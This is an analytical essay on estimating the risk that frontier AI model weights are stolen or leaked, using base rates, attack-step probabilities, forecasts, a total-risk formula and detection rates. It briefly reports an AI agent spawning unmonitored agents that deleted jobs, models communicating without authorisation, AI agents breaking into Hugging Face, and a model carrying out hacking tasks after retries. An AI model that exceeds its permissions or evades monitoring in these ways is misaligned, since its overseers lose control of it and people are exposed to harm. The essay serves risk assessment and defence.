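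A bound of 10% is compatible with a true probability of 8% or of 0.1%. To lower the bound to 2%, the five companies would need about 150 company-years without a theft, or 30 years each. One theft in the 30 company-years would raise the bound to about 15%.

This assumes that every theft becomes known. If only half do, the upper bound doubles to 19%. It rises to 38% if one in four does and to 95% if one in ten does, at which point the absence of known thefts barely limits the estimate.

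The years in the count also differ from one another. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022, recalled in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that he and one colleague, both part-time, were the company's only security staff that year. Models were also much less worth stealing then. It isn't obvious whether including those years overstates or understates today's risk.

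Cases from outside AI can inform the estimate, but the result depends on which cases are chosen. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage mentions both the Chinese hackers who stole millions of security-clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management and the private keys that underpin secure websites, which would be worth billions of dollars to a thief but which their holders routinely keep safe. As with the keys, few people need direct access to weights, but weights sit on large, busy computer systems, as the applications did.

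Counting thefts also ignores near misses, such as the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's report, unauthorised users could access the model for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, so the count stays at zero, but the episode is evidence about how well Anthropic and its suppliers control access.

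### Breaking an attack into steps

A developer can also list the steps of a successful theft and estimate the probability of each, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The figures here are invented and describe one operation by an OC3 criminal group against Model A.

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Get into a staff account | 80% |
| Reach the network that holds the weights | 10% |
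| Get around two-person approval | 10% |
| Get a usable copy out before anyone stops the transfer | 25% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.2% chance of success per operation. If criminals mount ten such operations a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%. The method is useful because a red team can test individual steps, such as getting from a staff account to the network that holds the weights.

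The total is very sensitive to small errors. If each of the last three probabilities is twice as high, the result is 1.6% per operation and about 15% a year. The calculation also treats the ten operations as independent. If they all depend on the same unknown flaw, ten attempts are little more likely to succeed than one.

The number of attempts is hard to know. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, but no similar public count exists for operations against AI companies. RAND also warns that estimating the likelihood of an attack from its cost, as some analysts do, is misleading for states, because a state that has already built its tools pays much less for each further operation.

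A chain like the one in the table covers only one route, so the developer has to add the others, including those through staff. Dean (2025) offers a starting point for staff in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. He assumed that about 0.5% of employees with access to the most sensitive research at the leading US company were leaking secrets to China, roughly the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff. He expected the rate to peak at 1% in 2026.

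If each person with access has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, a company that cuts access from 1,000 people to 200 should expect one compromised person with access instead of five. The chance of having at least one would still be 63%. Such a person may not be able to copy weights, but could tell outsiders where the files are and who approves transfers.

### Asking experts

Experts may know about cases that never became public, and they can consider a company's specific defences. But they seldom find out whether their estimates of theft were right, so they get little practice at making good ones. They can also disagree widely, as RAND's panel did about what would stop the strongest states.

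Dean anonymously polled security professionals at AI security workshops on whether a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. He reports a strong consensus that one would, which he takes as a sign that current security is far from adequate against states. But people who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most of their colleagues. The question also covered every state and every US developer for nearly five years, so a respondent could answer "probably" and still think each company fairly safe in any one year.

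A developer will get more useful estimates from experts if it gives them a list of files, a class of attacker, fixed dates and an honest description of the defences. Each expert should write down a number and the reasons for it before hearing from the others. The developer should keep the individual answers. If five experts say 2% and five say 40%, the average of 21% matches nobody's estimate, and the reason for the split is more informative.

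### Forecasting sites and prediction markets

A forecast on a public site has a deadline, after which someone checks it against what happened. People can then see who forecasts well, but only for events that become public.

Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available...* (2022) was a forecasting question about whether the weights of OPT-175B, a Meta language model, would be leaked or hacked before 2023. The 57 forecasters gave this a 1% probability, and it did not happen. About two months after the deadline, a different Meta model, LLaMA, leaked. The forecast may have been good for OPT-175B, but it would have been a poor guide to LLaMA's risk of leaking.

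The closest thing to a current public forecast is Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...*, which stood at 41% around May 2026. It resolves "yes" if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that a proprietary model's weights were stolen in a cyberattack. Spread evenly over four companies and the seven months then remaining, 41% comes to about 20% a year for each company. That is twice the upper bound from 30 company-years without a theft, even though the forecast excludes thefts that the victim does not disclose.

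Two automated traders on the same market argued for 18% and 25%. One reasoned that the attack has to succeed, the attackers have to take weights rather than something else, and the company has to announce it, although companies have a strong incentive to play down a breach. By the same conversion, 18% comes to about 8% a year for each company. The price was also easy to move, since a single bet of 78 units of play money lowered it from 43.3% to 39.6%.

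Smaller markets are even less reliable. Manifold's *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31*, about Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, put the probability of a leak at 75% when it had four traders and 11% when it had six. The market on Russian theft stands at 50% with three traders, which may just be where it opened.

Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...* (2026) is about the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Its 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that investigators would confirm before 2027 that the agents took any OpenAI weights. Here too, the forecast depends on what investigators find and publish, so the forecasters may think the chance of an undiscovered theft is higher than 7%.

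### Converting "state-proof" security into a yearly rate

A commenter on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a LessWrong post from late 2024, defined "state-proof" security as an 80% to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would fail over two years. The commenter appears to be Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

If the risk is the same in both years, the yearly probability of theft is

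q = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

where P is the probability of theft over T years. An 80% chance of getting through two years means a √0.8, or 89.4%, chance of getting through one, so q is about 10.6%. For 90%, q is about 5.1%. "State-proof" security would therefore still allow a yearly probability of theft of about 5% to 11%. Over five years, that comes to between 23% and 43%.

The definition covers only China. If a second state made an independent effort of equal strength, the probability that at least one of them succeeded within two years would rise from 10–20% to 19–36%.

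Greenblatt wrote that RAND's SL5 "roughly corresponds" to this definition, but RAND's wording is looser. RAND said only that someone could plausibly claim such a system stops "most" top-priority operations, and gave no percentage or time period. If "most" means just over half and a model faces one such operation lasting two years, the yearly probability of theft could be as high as about 29%. RAND's wording also describes the share of operations stopped, so a model that attracts more of them is more likely to be stolen at the same security level.

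Dean made the levels more exact in a different way. In his version, a company meets a level if it has a 95% chance of defeating a single attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. This matches Greenblatt's definition only if there are between two and four attempts in two years, so it can be less strict than it sounds. If six attempts follow one another within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

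Both definitions describe a goal, so 5% to 11% is not an estimate of the current risk at any company. Another commenter, jbash, doubted that anyone could reach the goal. jbash first took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three main aims, but Greenblatt explained that it meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year, at the level of RAND's OC5. Even then, jbash thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in regular use for two years, and predicted that companies would never accept the isolation and supply-chain rules that RAND describes.

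Brundage is more optimistic. He argues that weights are relatively easy to defend because the files are very large and almost nobody needs to read them directly, so a data centre can let the model's answers out while limiting all other outgoing data. He doesn't give a probability, and he agrees that companies' current plans won't stop the most sophisticated states.

The published numbers measure quite different things:

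| Source | Event | Probability | Type of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2022 | OPT-175B leaks or hackers publish it before 2023 | 1% | Forecast |
| Greenblatt, late 2024 | A top-priority Chinese effort beats "state-proof" security within two years | 10–20% | Definition |
| Dean, April 2025 | One attempt of under two months beats security of the matching level | 5% | Definition |
| Habryka, November 2025 | Amazon, Google or Microsoft considers stealing Claude worth the risk within a year | 6% | Personal guess |
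| Manifold, about May 2026 | One of four companies announces before 2027 that a cyberattack took its weights | 41% | Market price |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Confirmation before 2027 that the Hugging Face intruders took OpenAI weights | 7% | Forecast |

None of them gives the probability that a particular class of attacker will steal a particular company's model in a given year. A developer still has to make that estimate itself, but can use them to check whether the result is in a sensible range. Dean's scenario, in which China steals the leading US model in early 2027, is even less suitable as an estimate, because it describes one way things could go in detail without assigning a probability to the theft.

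### Why the rate changes over time

The yearly conversions assume a constant rate, which is unlikely, partly because models are becoming more valuable. Brundage expected training runs to cost more than Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, which reportedly cost about $1 billion. A state that would otherwise have to spend that much on training can justify a very expensive theft. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that unreleased models will be especially attractive to China because they are likely to be more capable at software engineering and scientific research.

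Attackers also have better tools. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and concludes that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets, with fewer resources. In the step-by-step estimate, this could raise both the number of operations and the chance that each step succeeds. Defenders can use the same tools, but Anthropic expects AI capabilities to improve faster than defences (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*).

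The same commentary reports two more reasons why Anthropic expects theft to get harder to prevent. First, as the company adds computing power from more providers, some with weaker security than others, attackers have more places to target. Second, as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or distil its models through the normal service, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. A developer that improves its customer checks may therefore need to revise its estimate of the probability of theft.

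The rate can also fall. A company may move its weights to fewer sites or introduce an egress limit, and an old model becomes less worth stealing once open-weight models match it. The estimate should use a separate probability for each period to account for such changes. If the probability is 2% in the first year, 4% in the second and 8% in the third, the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92, or about 13%. Using the first year's rate for all three years would give about 6%.

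### Reporting the estimate

The developer should report a range for the probability of theft by each class of attacker, and the main judgement behind each range. A single combined number hides how many groups can steal the weights and what kind of groups they are, and *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that both matter.

For Model A, the report might look like this. The numbers are again invented.

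| Attacker | Probability of theft or leak, 3 August 2026 to 30 June 2027 | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2 | 0.1–0.5% | Much stronger testers failed in November |
| OC3 outsiders | 0.5–2% | About ten serious attempts, with better AI tools by spring |
| Staff of the developer or its supplier | 0.4–1.5% | Nobody can copy a file alone, but the supplier's August logs are incomplete |
| OC4 and OC5 | 10–50% | Experts disagree, and no available test can settle it |

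The rows up to OC3 combine to a range of about 1% to 4%. This doesn't support the safety case's claim of at most 2%, because much of the range lies above 2%. The developer shouldn't just report the midpoint of the range or pick the method that happens to give 2%.

The claim does not cover the last row, but the people approving the model should still see it because they are assuming that a state would keep stolen weights to itself. That assumption matters far more if the chance of theft by a state is 50% than if it is 1%.

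The developer also needs to explain what each range means, such as the spread of the experts' answers or the result of changing the least certain steps in the calculation. A reviewer should be able to see who made the estimate and when, how many attempts they assumed, and how likely they thought a theft was to be discovered. With those details, someone who disagrees about one step can change it and see whether the conclusion still holds.

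## Adding theft to the risk estimate

The developer of Model A estimated a chance of about 1% to 4% that anyone up to OC3 would steal or leak the weights. To see what this means for safety, the developer has to combine it with the probability that the model leads to the harm while the developer controls it and the probability that it does so once someone else has the weights.

### The formula

In any given period, either someone takes the weights or nobody does. Let p be the probability that someone takes them, through theft or a leak. If nobody does, the harm happens with probability c, the risk under controlled deployment, which covers jailbreaks, badly vetted users and anything else that can go wrong with the served model. If someone does, the harm happens with probability s, the post-theft risk. Weighting each risk by the chance that it applies gives

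total risk = (1 − p)c + ps

Suppose c is 0.1%, s is 5% and p is 4%. The first part is 0.96 × 0.1%, or 0.096%, and the second is 0.04 × 5%, or 0.2%. The total is 0.296%, about three times the 0.1% estimate in a safety case that leaves out theft.

Both c and s have to refer to the same harm, but s has no end date, and neither does the goal about harm after a theft in Model A's safety case. The post-theft risk also includes harm through the developer's own service, since the developer will probably keep serving the model after a theft. If the developer wants to estimate only the harm from the stolen copy, it can use c + ps instead, as the sample safety case for Model A does. With the same numbers this gives 0.3%, so the difference is negligible when the risks are small.

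A developer that starts from a limit L on the total risk can turn the formula around to find how secure the weights must be:

p ≤ (L − c) ÷ (s − c)

To keep the illustrative total at 0.15%, p must be at most 0.05 ÷ 4.9, or about 1%. For Model A, the limit was 10 in 10,000, misuse of the service accounted for 5 in 10,000, and the risk after a theft was 2%. The chance of theft can therefore be at most 2.5%, which is within the developer's range of 1% to 4%. If c is above the limit, no amount of security is enough, and the developer has to improve its filters first.

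### Where better filters stop helping

Better filters lower c but leave ps unchanged. With a 4% chance of theft and a 5% post-theft risk, even perfect filters would leave a total of 0.2%, which is above the limit of 0.15%. These are the effects of several changes to the first example:

| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.296% |
| Halve c | 0.248% |
| Reduce c to zero | 0.200% |
| Halve p | 0.198% |
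| Halve s | 0.196% |

Halving the chance of theft therefore reduces the risk slightly more than making the filters perfect. Halving p reduces the risk more than halving c whenever p is greater than c/s, which is 2% in this example. A developer also has to compare costs, since halving the chance of theft may be much more expensive than halving the number of successful jailbreaks.

Past this point, the developer has to reduce p or s. Some measures outside the company reduce s. In their safety case for misuse safeguards, Clymer and colleagues point out that society can lower either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines as examples. These measures work against people using a stolen copy as well as those using the official service. However, the same report finds little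 evidence of how well they work against AI-related risks, and a developer can't carry out most of them alone. Once a model is trained, its developer can usually do more about security than about any other part of the problem.

### Different thieves, shared weaknesses and early theft

A single p and s conceal large differences between thieves. A developer can estimate both for each class of attacker, multiply them and add up the results. This slightly overstates the risk if two classes might both steal the model. The following numbers are illustrative:

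| Who takes the weights | p | s | p × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs and lone professionals | 0.5% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Criminal groups | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Staff of the developer or a supplier | 1.5% | 6% | 0.09% |
| States | 20% | 0.5% | 0.10% |

The first three rows add up to the 4% chance of theft and the 0.2% of risk in the original example. The value of s is highest for staff because an angry employee might publish the weights. For states, s is based on an assumed 10% chance that the stolen copy gets out and an assumed 5% chance of harm if it does. A state is five times as likely to take the weights as everyone else combined, but accounts for half as much risk. Including states raises the total to 0.376%. A developer that assumes states will keep the weights to themselves is setting s to zero for states, and a reviewer can test how much the estimate depends on that assumption.

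The estimates also need to allow for weaknesses that affect both c and p. For example, the same administrators may manage the filters and the weights, so an intruder with one of their passwords could switch off the filters and copy the weights. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company's staff and systems are sound, in which case c is 0.05% and p is 2%, and a 10% chance of a serious weakness, in which case c is 0.55% and p is 22%. The averages are still 0.1% and 4%, and the average total is 0.287%, slightly lower than before. But the total is 0.149% without the weakness and 1.529% with it. Reporting only the average would hide a one-in-ten chance that the risk is ten times the limit. The developer should report both cases and look for evidence about which one it is in.

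A link between p and s raises the average of p × s. The two are linked because a more capable model is both more attractive to steal and more dangerous once stolen. If the developer thinks it equally likely that p and s are both 2%, or that p is 6% and s is 8%, then p averages 4% and s averages 5%. Multiplying those averages gives 0.2%, which understates the risk because the average of p × s is 0.26%.

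Finally, someone may steal the weights before release, when there are no public users and c is close to zero. The developer can give this period its own probability of theft, p₀, and post-theft risk, s₀:

total risk = p₀s₀ + (1 − p₀)[(1 − p₁)c + p₁s₁]

Here p₁ and s₁ apply after release. Suppose p₀ is 1%, s₀ is 8%, p₁ is 3%, and c and s₁ are 0.1% and 5% as before. The total is about 0.32%. The risk from a stolen model is higher before release because the thief gets it before anyone outside the company has anything like it. If the developer cancels the release, the risk from public users disappears, but the 0.08% from an early theft remains.

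### The 2025 misuse safety case leaves theft out

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a quantitative "uplift model", which estimates how much expected yearly damage a safeguarded AI assistant adds compared with having no assistant. To calculate the expected damage in each case, the developer multiplies the number of attempts by the damage per success and by the average chance of success, which depends on how long novices spend on an attempt. None of these terms accounts for theft. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the paper, lists tests of safeguards, tests of dangerous abilities and threat modelling as the inputs, but not weight security.

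Adding theft would be fairly easy because the developer already estimates how much damage novices would do with an unrestricted assistant. If U(post) is the uplift with safeguards and U(pre) is the uplift without them, the uplift including theft is approximately

(1 − p)U(post) + pU(pre)

If the unrestricted assistant adds 50 times as much expected damage as the safeguarded one, a 4% chance of a leak multiplies the uplift by 2.96, as in the first example.

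The unrestricted figure is a starting point for estimating risk after a theft. The uplift model uses a fixed number of attempts per year, but news of a leak could lead more people to try. It also covers only novices, and a thief could sell the weights to a better-funded group. On the other hand, a novice with a stolen copy has to find a way to run it, unlike a user of the official service.

When Clymer and colleagues simulated the failure of every safeguard, the yearly risk rose quickly and then levelled off much higher. After a leak, it would stay that high for as long as the model remained useful to attackers.

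### What a thief needs

The risk after a theft is easier to estimate in steps. In an illustrative case, the stolen copy has a 25% chance of reaching someone who wants to cause the harm. If it does, there is an 80% chance that they can run it without being stopped, and then a 25% chance that they succeed. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of harm after a theft. The first step has to include people who receive the weights from the thief, since *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale.

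Hardware is an obstacle for an individual, but not for a group with some money. On chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, a two-terabyte model needs at least 11 chips, and a 500-gigabyte compressed copy needs three. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a 100-million-token attack on a simulated company network costs about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those figures use the developers' advertised prices. A thief would pay more per token, because a commercial service shares its machines among many customers.

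A safety case about hacking shouldn't assume that the cost of running a model will stop a criminal group. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws and built an attack that could read files and steal passwords from anyone who loaded a web page.

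The thief also needs enough skill to set up the model, although free software for running open-weight models handles much of the setup. Secrecy matters most to a thief who wants to keep using the model unnoticed. A public hosting service might recognise the model, so the thief would probably rent machines under a false name or buy them. A thief who publishes the weights can leave all of this to the people who download them.

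The developer should assume that the model's trained refusals will be gone and assess the worst case under malicious fine-tuning, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends for open-weight models. Often an attacker would not need to retrain the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers tried again a few times until it complied.

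Experience with open-weight models offers a rough but hard-to-interpret check on the final step. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws in October 2026 that strained security teams. His best guess was that more people were working behind the scenes to patch the internet. Such a wave can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, that attackers are using more of them, or both, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much harm one more capable model would cause.

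### How long the advantage lasts

A stolen model gives its holder an advantage until people can download an equally capable one. The time lag between closed and open-weight models therefore helps estimate how long the added risk from a theft lasts.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding when a public closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Other general measures give slightly longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's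 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete.

A safety case needs the gap between open and closed models on the dangerous ability, which may differ from the gap in general ability. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on comparing GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October 2026, with earlier closed models. In July, AISI had found gaps of four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on longer attacks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned against applying these results to other abilities. There is less evidence for biology. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, in The Next Web, reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two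 leading closed models on both biological and cyber tasks.

Public tests may also make the gap look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Models may do better on public tests because the questions, or similar ones, were in their training data.

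A thief's lead over users of open models starts when the thief steals the weights, even if the developer hasn't released the model yet. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a thief takes a nearly finished model two months before its release, and open models match it six months after release, the thief keeps that lead for eight months.

The estimate of s can then account for the length of the advantage. Suppose the stolen copy adds 5% to the probability of the harm over six months, at a steady rate of about 0.85% a month. Then s would be about 2.5% with a three-month advantage and about 7.4% with a nine-month one. Even the three-month figure gives a total of 0.197% in the first example, nearly twice the risk without theft. A steady rate is a simplification, because attackers need time to set up the model and plan.

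All these measurements describe how quickly open models caught up in the past. A developer with an unusually large lead should allow for a longer gap and revise the estimate when a new open-weight model appears.

### The objection that open models will catch up anyway

Preventing the theft of a model may seem hardly worthwhile if everyone will soon be able to download an equally capable one. Uren (2026) took a similar view of Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The EU's Code of Practice also partly reflects this argument, since its security commitment exempts models less capable than at least one model with public weights.

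The objection holds for a model whose dangerous ability is already freely available. This requires an open-weight model that is as good at the harmful task after retraining and with the same tools, and about as cheap to run. An old model with no advantage on any of these counts is hardly worth stealing for misuse. The developer should still compare the models on the particular ability, because a model can be weaker overall but better at one dangerous task. For example, a variant specially trained in hacking may have no open equivalent even if its parent model does.

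The objection fails in the months before open models catch up, and those months can be very valuable. For example, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that attackers now had access to a model with similarly strong abilities. If someone had stolen and published Mythos Preview in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws at the same time as the defenders.

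Uren's argument was therefore premature in June, when the best open-weight model AISI had tested roughly matched closed models from the previous November and February. The argument has become much stronger since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the open-weight model matched Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks. A hacker would probably gain less from stealing Mythos 5 in December than from stealing it in July.

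An intruder who remains in the developer's network could also steal each new model and so keep the advantage. The developer should not count rivals' closed models as alternatives, because a filtered service doesn't give its users the unrestricted ability. If every company argued that its own security hardly mattered because the others had similar models, all of them could be wrong.

### Marginal and total risk

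The objection is about marginal risk, the risk that something adds to what already exists. Total risk is the probability of the harm from all sources. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of open models and found that there was not yet enough research to measure it well.

Suppose the yearly risk of a certain kind of attack is 1% when the dangerous ability isn't freely available and 3% when it is. Publishing stolen weights before open models catch up could add up to two percentage points. Publishing them afterwards would add almost nothing, because the risk would already be 3%. A developer could then truthfully report that its marginal risk had fallen, even though the overall risk had risen.

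Small additions can also accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which each model adds only slightly to the risk of the ones before it. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and ten models each add 0.1 percentage points, each model stays under a marginal limit of 0.15 points, but the total risk doubles. To prevent this, the report recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk.

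The top claim for Model A is about marginal risk, because it limits what the model "adds" to the probability of an attack. The developer should therefore state what it is comparing the model with, including the open-weight models available on a given date. It should use the same comparison for c and s, and not update it just because a new open-weight model makes the result look better. A later comparison is still useful for deciding how much security an ageing model needs. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm a model could cause later, since people can develop it further. People can also develop a stolen model further, so the developer should repeat the comparison using the best tools and retraining then available for both Model A and the open-weight models.

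## Allowing for theft that nobody notices

A developer can repeat these comparisons on schedule and still not know that someone already has the weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the service runs as before. All the figures that describe the deployment can still look good after the safety argument has failed, including the number of requests the filters block, the results of jailbreak tests, and the number of banned accounts.

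In the first example of the total-risk formula, the total risk allowing for theft was about 0.3%. A developer that misses a theft will keep reporting that figure, although the true risk after the theft is 5%.

Companies discover many other failures because something breaks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, outside the company's monitoring. The agent started other agents, and Anthropic found out about them only because one deleted many jobs. If that agent had only copied a file, nobody would have had a reason to look.

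### What silence is worth

The absence of an alert is evidence against theft, but how strong it is depends on the developer's chance of noticing one. Let p be the probability that someone has taken the weights, estimated before considering whether there was an alert. Let d be the probability that the developer would have noticed by now if they had. If there are no false alarms, silence can mean only that a theft went unnoticed, with probability p(1 − d), or that no theft happened, with probability 1 − p. Therefore

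P(theft, given no alert) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

With p at 5% and d at 60%, this is 2 ÷ 97, or about 2%. With d at 20%, it is 4 ÷ 99, or about 4%, so the silence hardly lowers the estimate from 5%. The table adds a 30% prior, the middle of the invented range for theft of Model A by a state.

| Chance of noticing a theft (d) | Chance of theft after silence, if p was 5% | Chance of theft after silence, if p was 30% |
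|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 30% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 26% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 15% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 4% |

A developer that has never tested its detection doesn't know which row applies, so it should use one near the top. It should also use a separate d for each class of attacker, since a state's best team is harder to notice than a criminal group.

The longer a developer goes without an alert, the less sure it may be that nobody has stolen the weights, because every year brings another chance of theft. Suppose that chance is 5% a year and the developer would notice one theft in five. After three years without an alert, the probability that someone has the weights is about 12%. If the developer would notice three thefts in five, the probability is about 6%.

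### How long intruders stay hidden

General data on break-ins give a rough idea of d. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Google's security firm Mandiant carried out in 2025. The median dwell time, meaning the time an intruder spends in a network before anyone finds them, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise largely to these two groups.

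Spies have reason to stay hidden because they lose access once discovered, unlike criminals who want a ransom and must reveal themselves to get paid. Someone stealing weights has a further reason to remain undetected, because the developer will probably train a better model within months. Kutscher reports that espionage groups hide in equipment such as routers and virtual private network (VPN) devices, which usually lack detection software and store little evidence. Some of their malware runs only in memory and survives the usual clean-up. Intruders using one such program, BRICKSTORM, stayed hidden for nearly 400 days.

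Many companies keep logs for only 90 days. The espionage victims took a median of 122 days to discover the break-in, so with 90-day logs, more than half would have deleted the record of it by then. They might know that someone had been in the network but not whether the intruder had reached the weights.

These figures also allow a rough check on egress limits. At a cap of 20 gigabytes a day, transferring a 500-gigabyte compressed copy takes 25 days. If victims discover espionage at a steady rate with a median of 122 days, the chance of discovery during the transfer is 1 − 0.5^(25/122), or about 13%. An AI company that watches its outgoing traffic closely should do better than the average victim, but the true median for espionage may be longer because Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

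Outsiders may have to wait even longer to learn of a breach. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from an employee forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models (Reuters, *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports*, 2024). *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. The public learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024. OpenAI did not alert the FBI, and nobody thought the hacker was linked to a foreign government (Fortune, 2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, had sent the board a memo warning that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

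For about 15 months, an outside reviewer who counted OpenAI's publicly known break-ins would have missed one that the whole company knew about. A reviewer who relies on public reports has to multiply the chance that the developer notices a theft by the chance that it discloses a theft it has noticed. If those are 60% and 50%, the reviewer's chance of learning about a theft, d, is 30%. If the prior chance of theft, p, is 5%, the chance that a theft has happened when none has been reported publicly is about 3.6%. For someone inside the company who knows of no theft, it is about 2.1%.

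### Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap

A failure at Anthropic shows how long a safety argument can rest on a false premise if nobody re-tests it, though the premise concerned filters rather than weights. In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that, until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, in many cases without any screening that could have stopped someone who wanted to make a known weapon.

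The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers flagged, so no flagged traffic reached a reviewer. In a risk report published in February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk as very low. It now says the risk at that time was low, and that it did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk in that report.

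Anthropic could at least check afterwards, because it still had transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It also concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

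The argument depended on the filters running wherever outsiders could use the model. Someone could have checked this in minutes by sending a harmless test request that the filters should block through each platform. Many premises about weight security, such as two-person approval, are nearly as easy to check. But a test on launch day doesn't show that a rule still works six months later, after several changes to the network.

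Anthropic may have had a good chance of noticing misuse on its main service, but on the feedback platforms the fault that let requests through also stopped them from being logged. An intruder with an administrator's password could similarly remove the evidence from the logs of a server that stores weights. The useful value of d is therefore the chance of noticing a thief who has already got far enough to copy the file, which may be much lower than the chance of noticing an ordinary intruder.

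The gap was not the only mistake of this kind. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that such errors often persist for a long time and at a large scale. The commentary quotes Anthropic's account of how misconfigured filters failed to keep certain transcripts out of its training data, which nobody noticed for several generations of models.

### Measuring detection

The developer can estimate d, the chance of detecting a theft, by having a red team try to copy dummy files of realistic size without warning the staff who handle alerts. If the staff catch 12 of 20 attempts, the best estimate of d is 60%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If p, the chance of theft before considering whether anything was detected, is 5%, then the chance that a theft has occurred when none was detected is between about 1% and 3.3%.

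An attempt should count as caught only if somebody acts on the alert. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, points out in a letter to Anthropic that a team at OpenAI had seen the company's models communicating without authorisation as early as late May 2026. According to OpenAI's report, nobody escalated the matter. If software flags 80% of attempts but staff follow up only half of those alerts, then d, the chance that an attempt is caught, is 40%.

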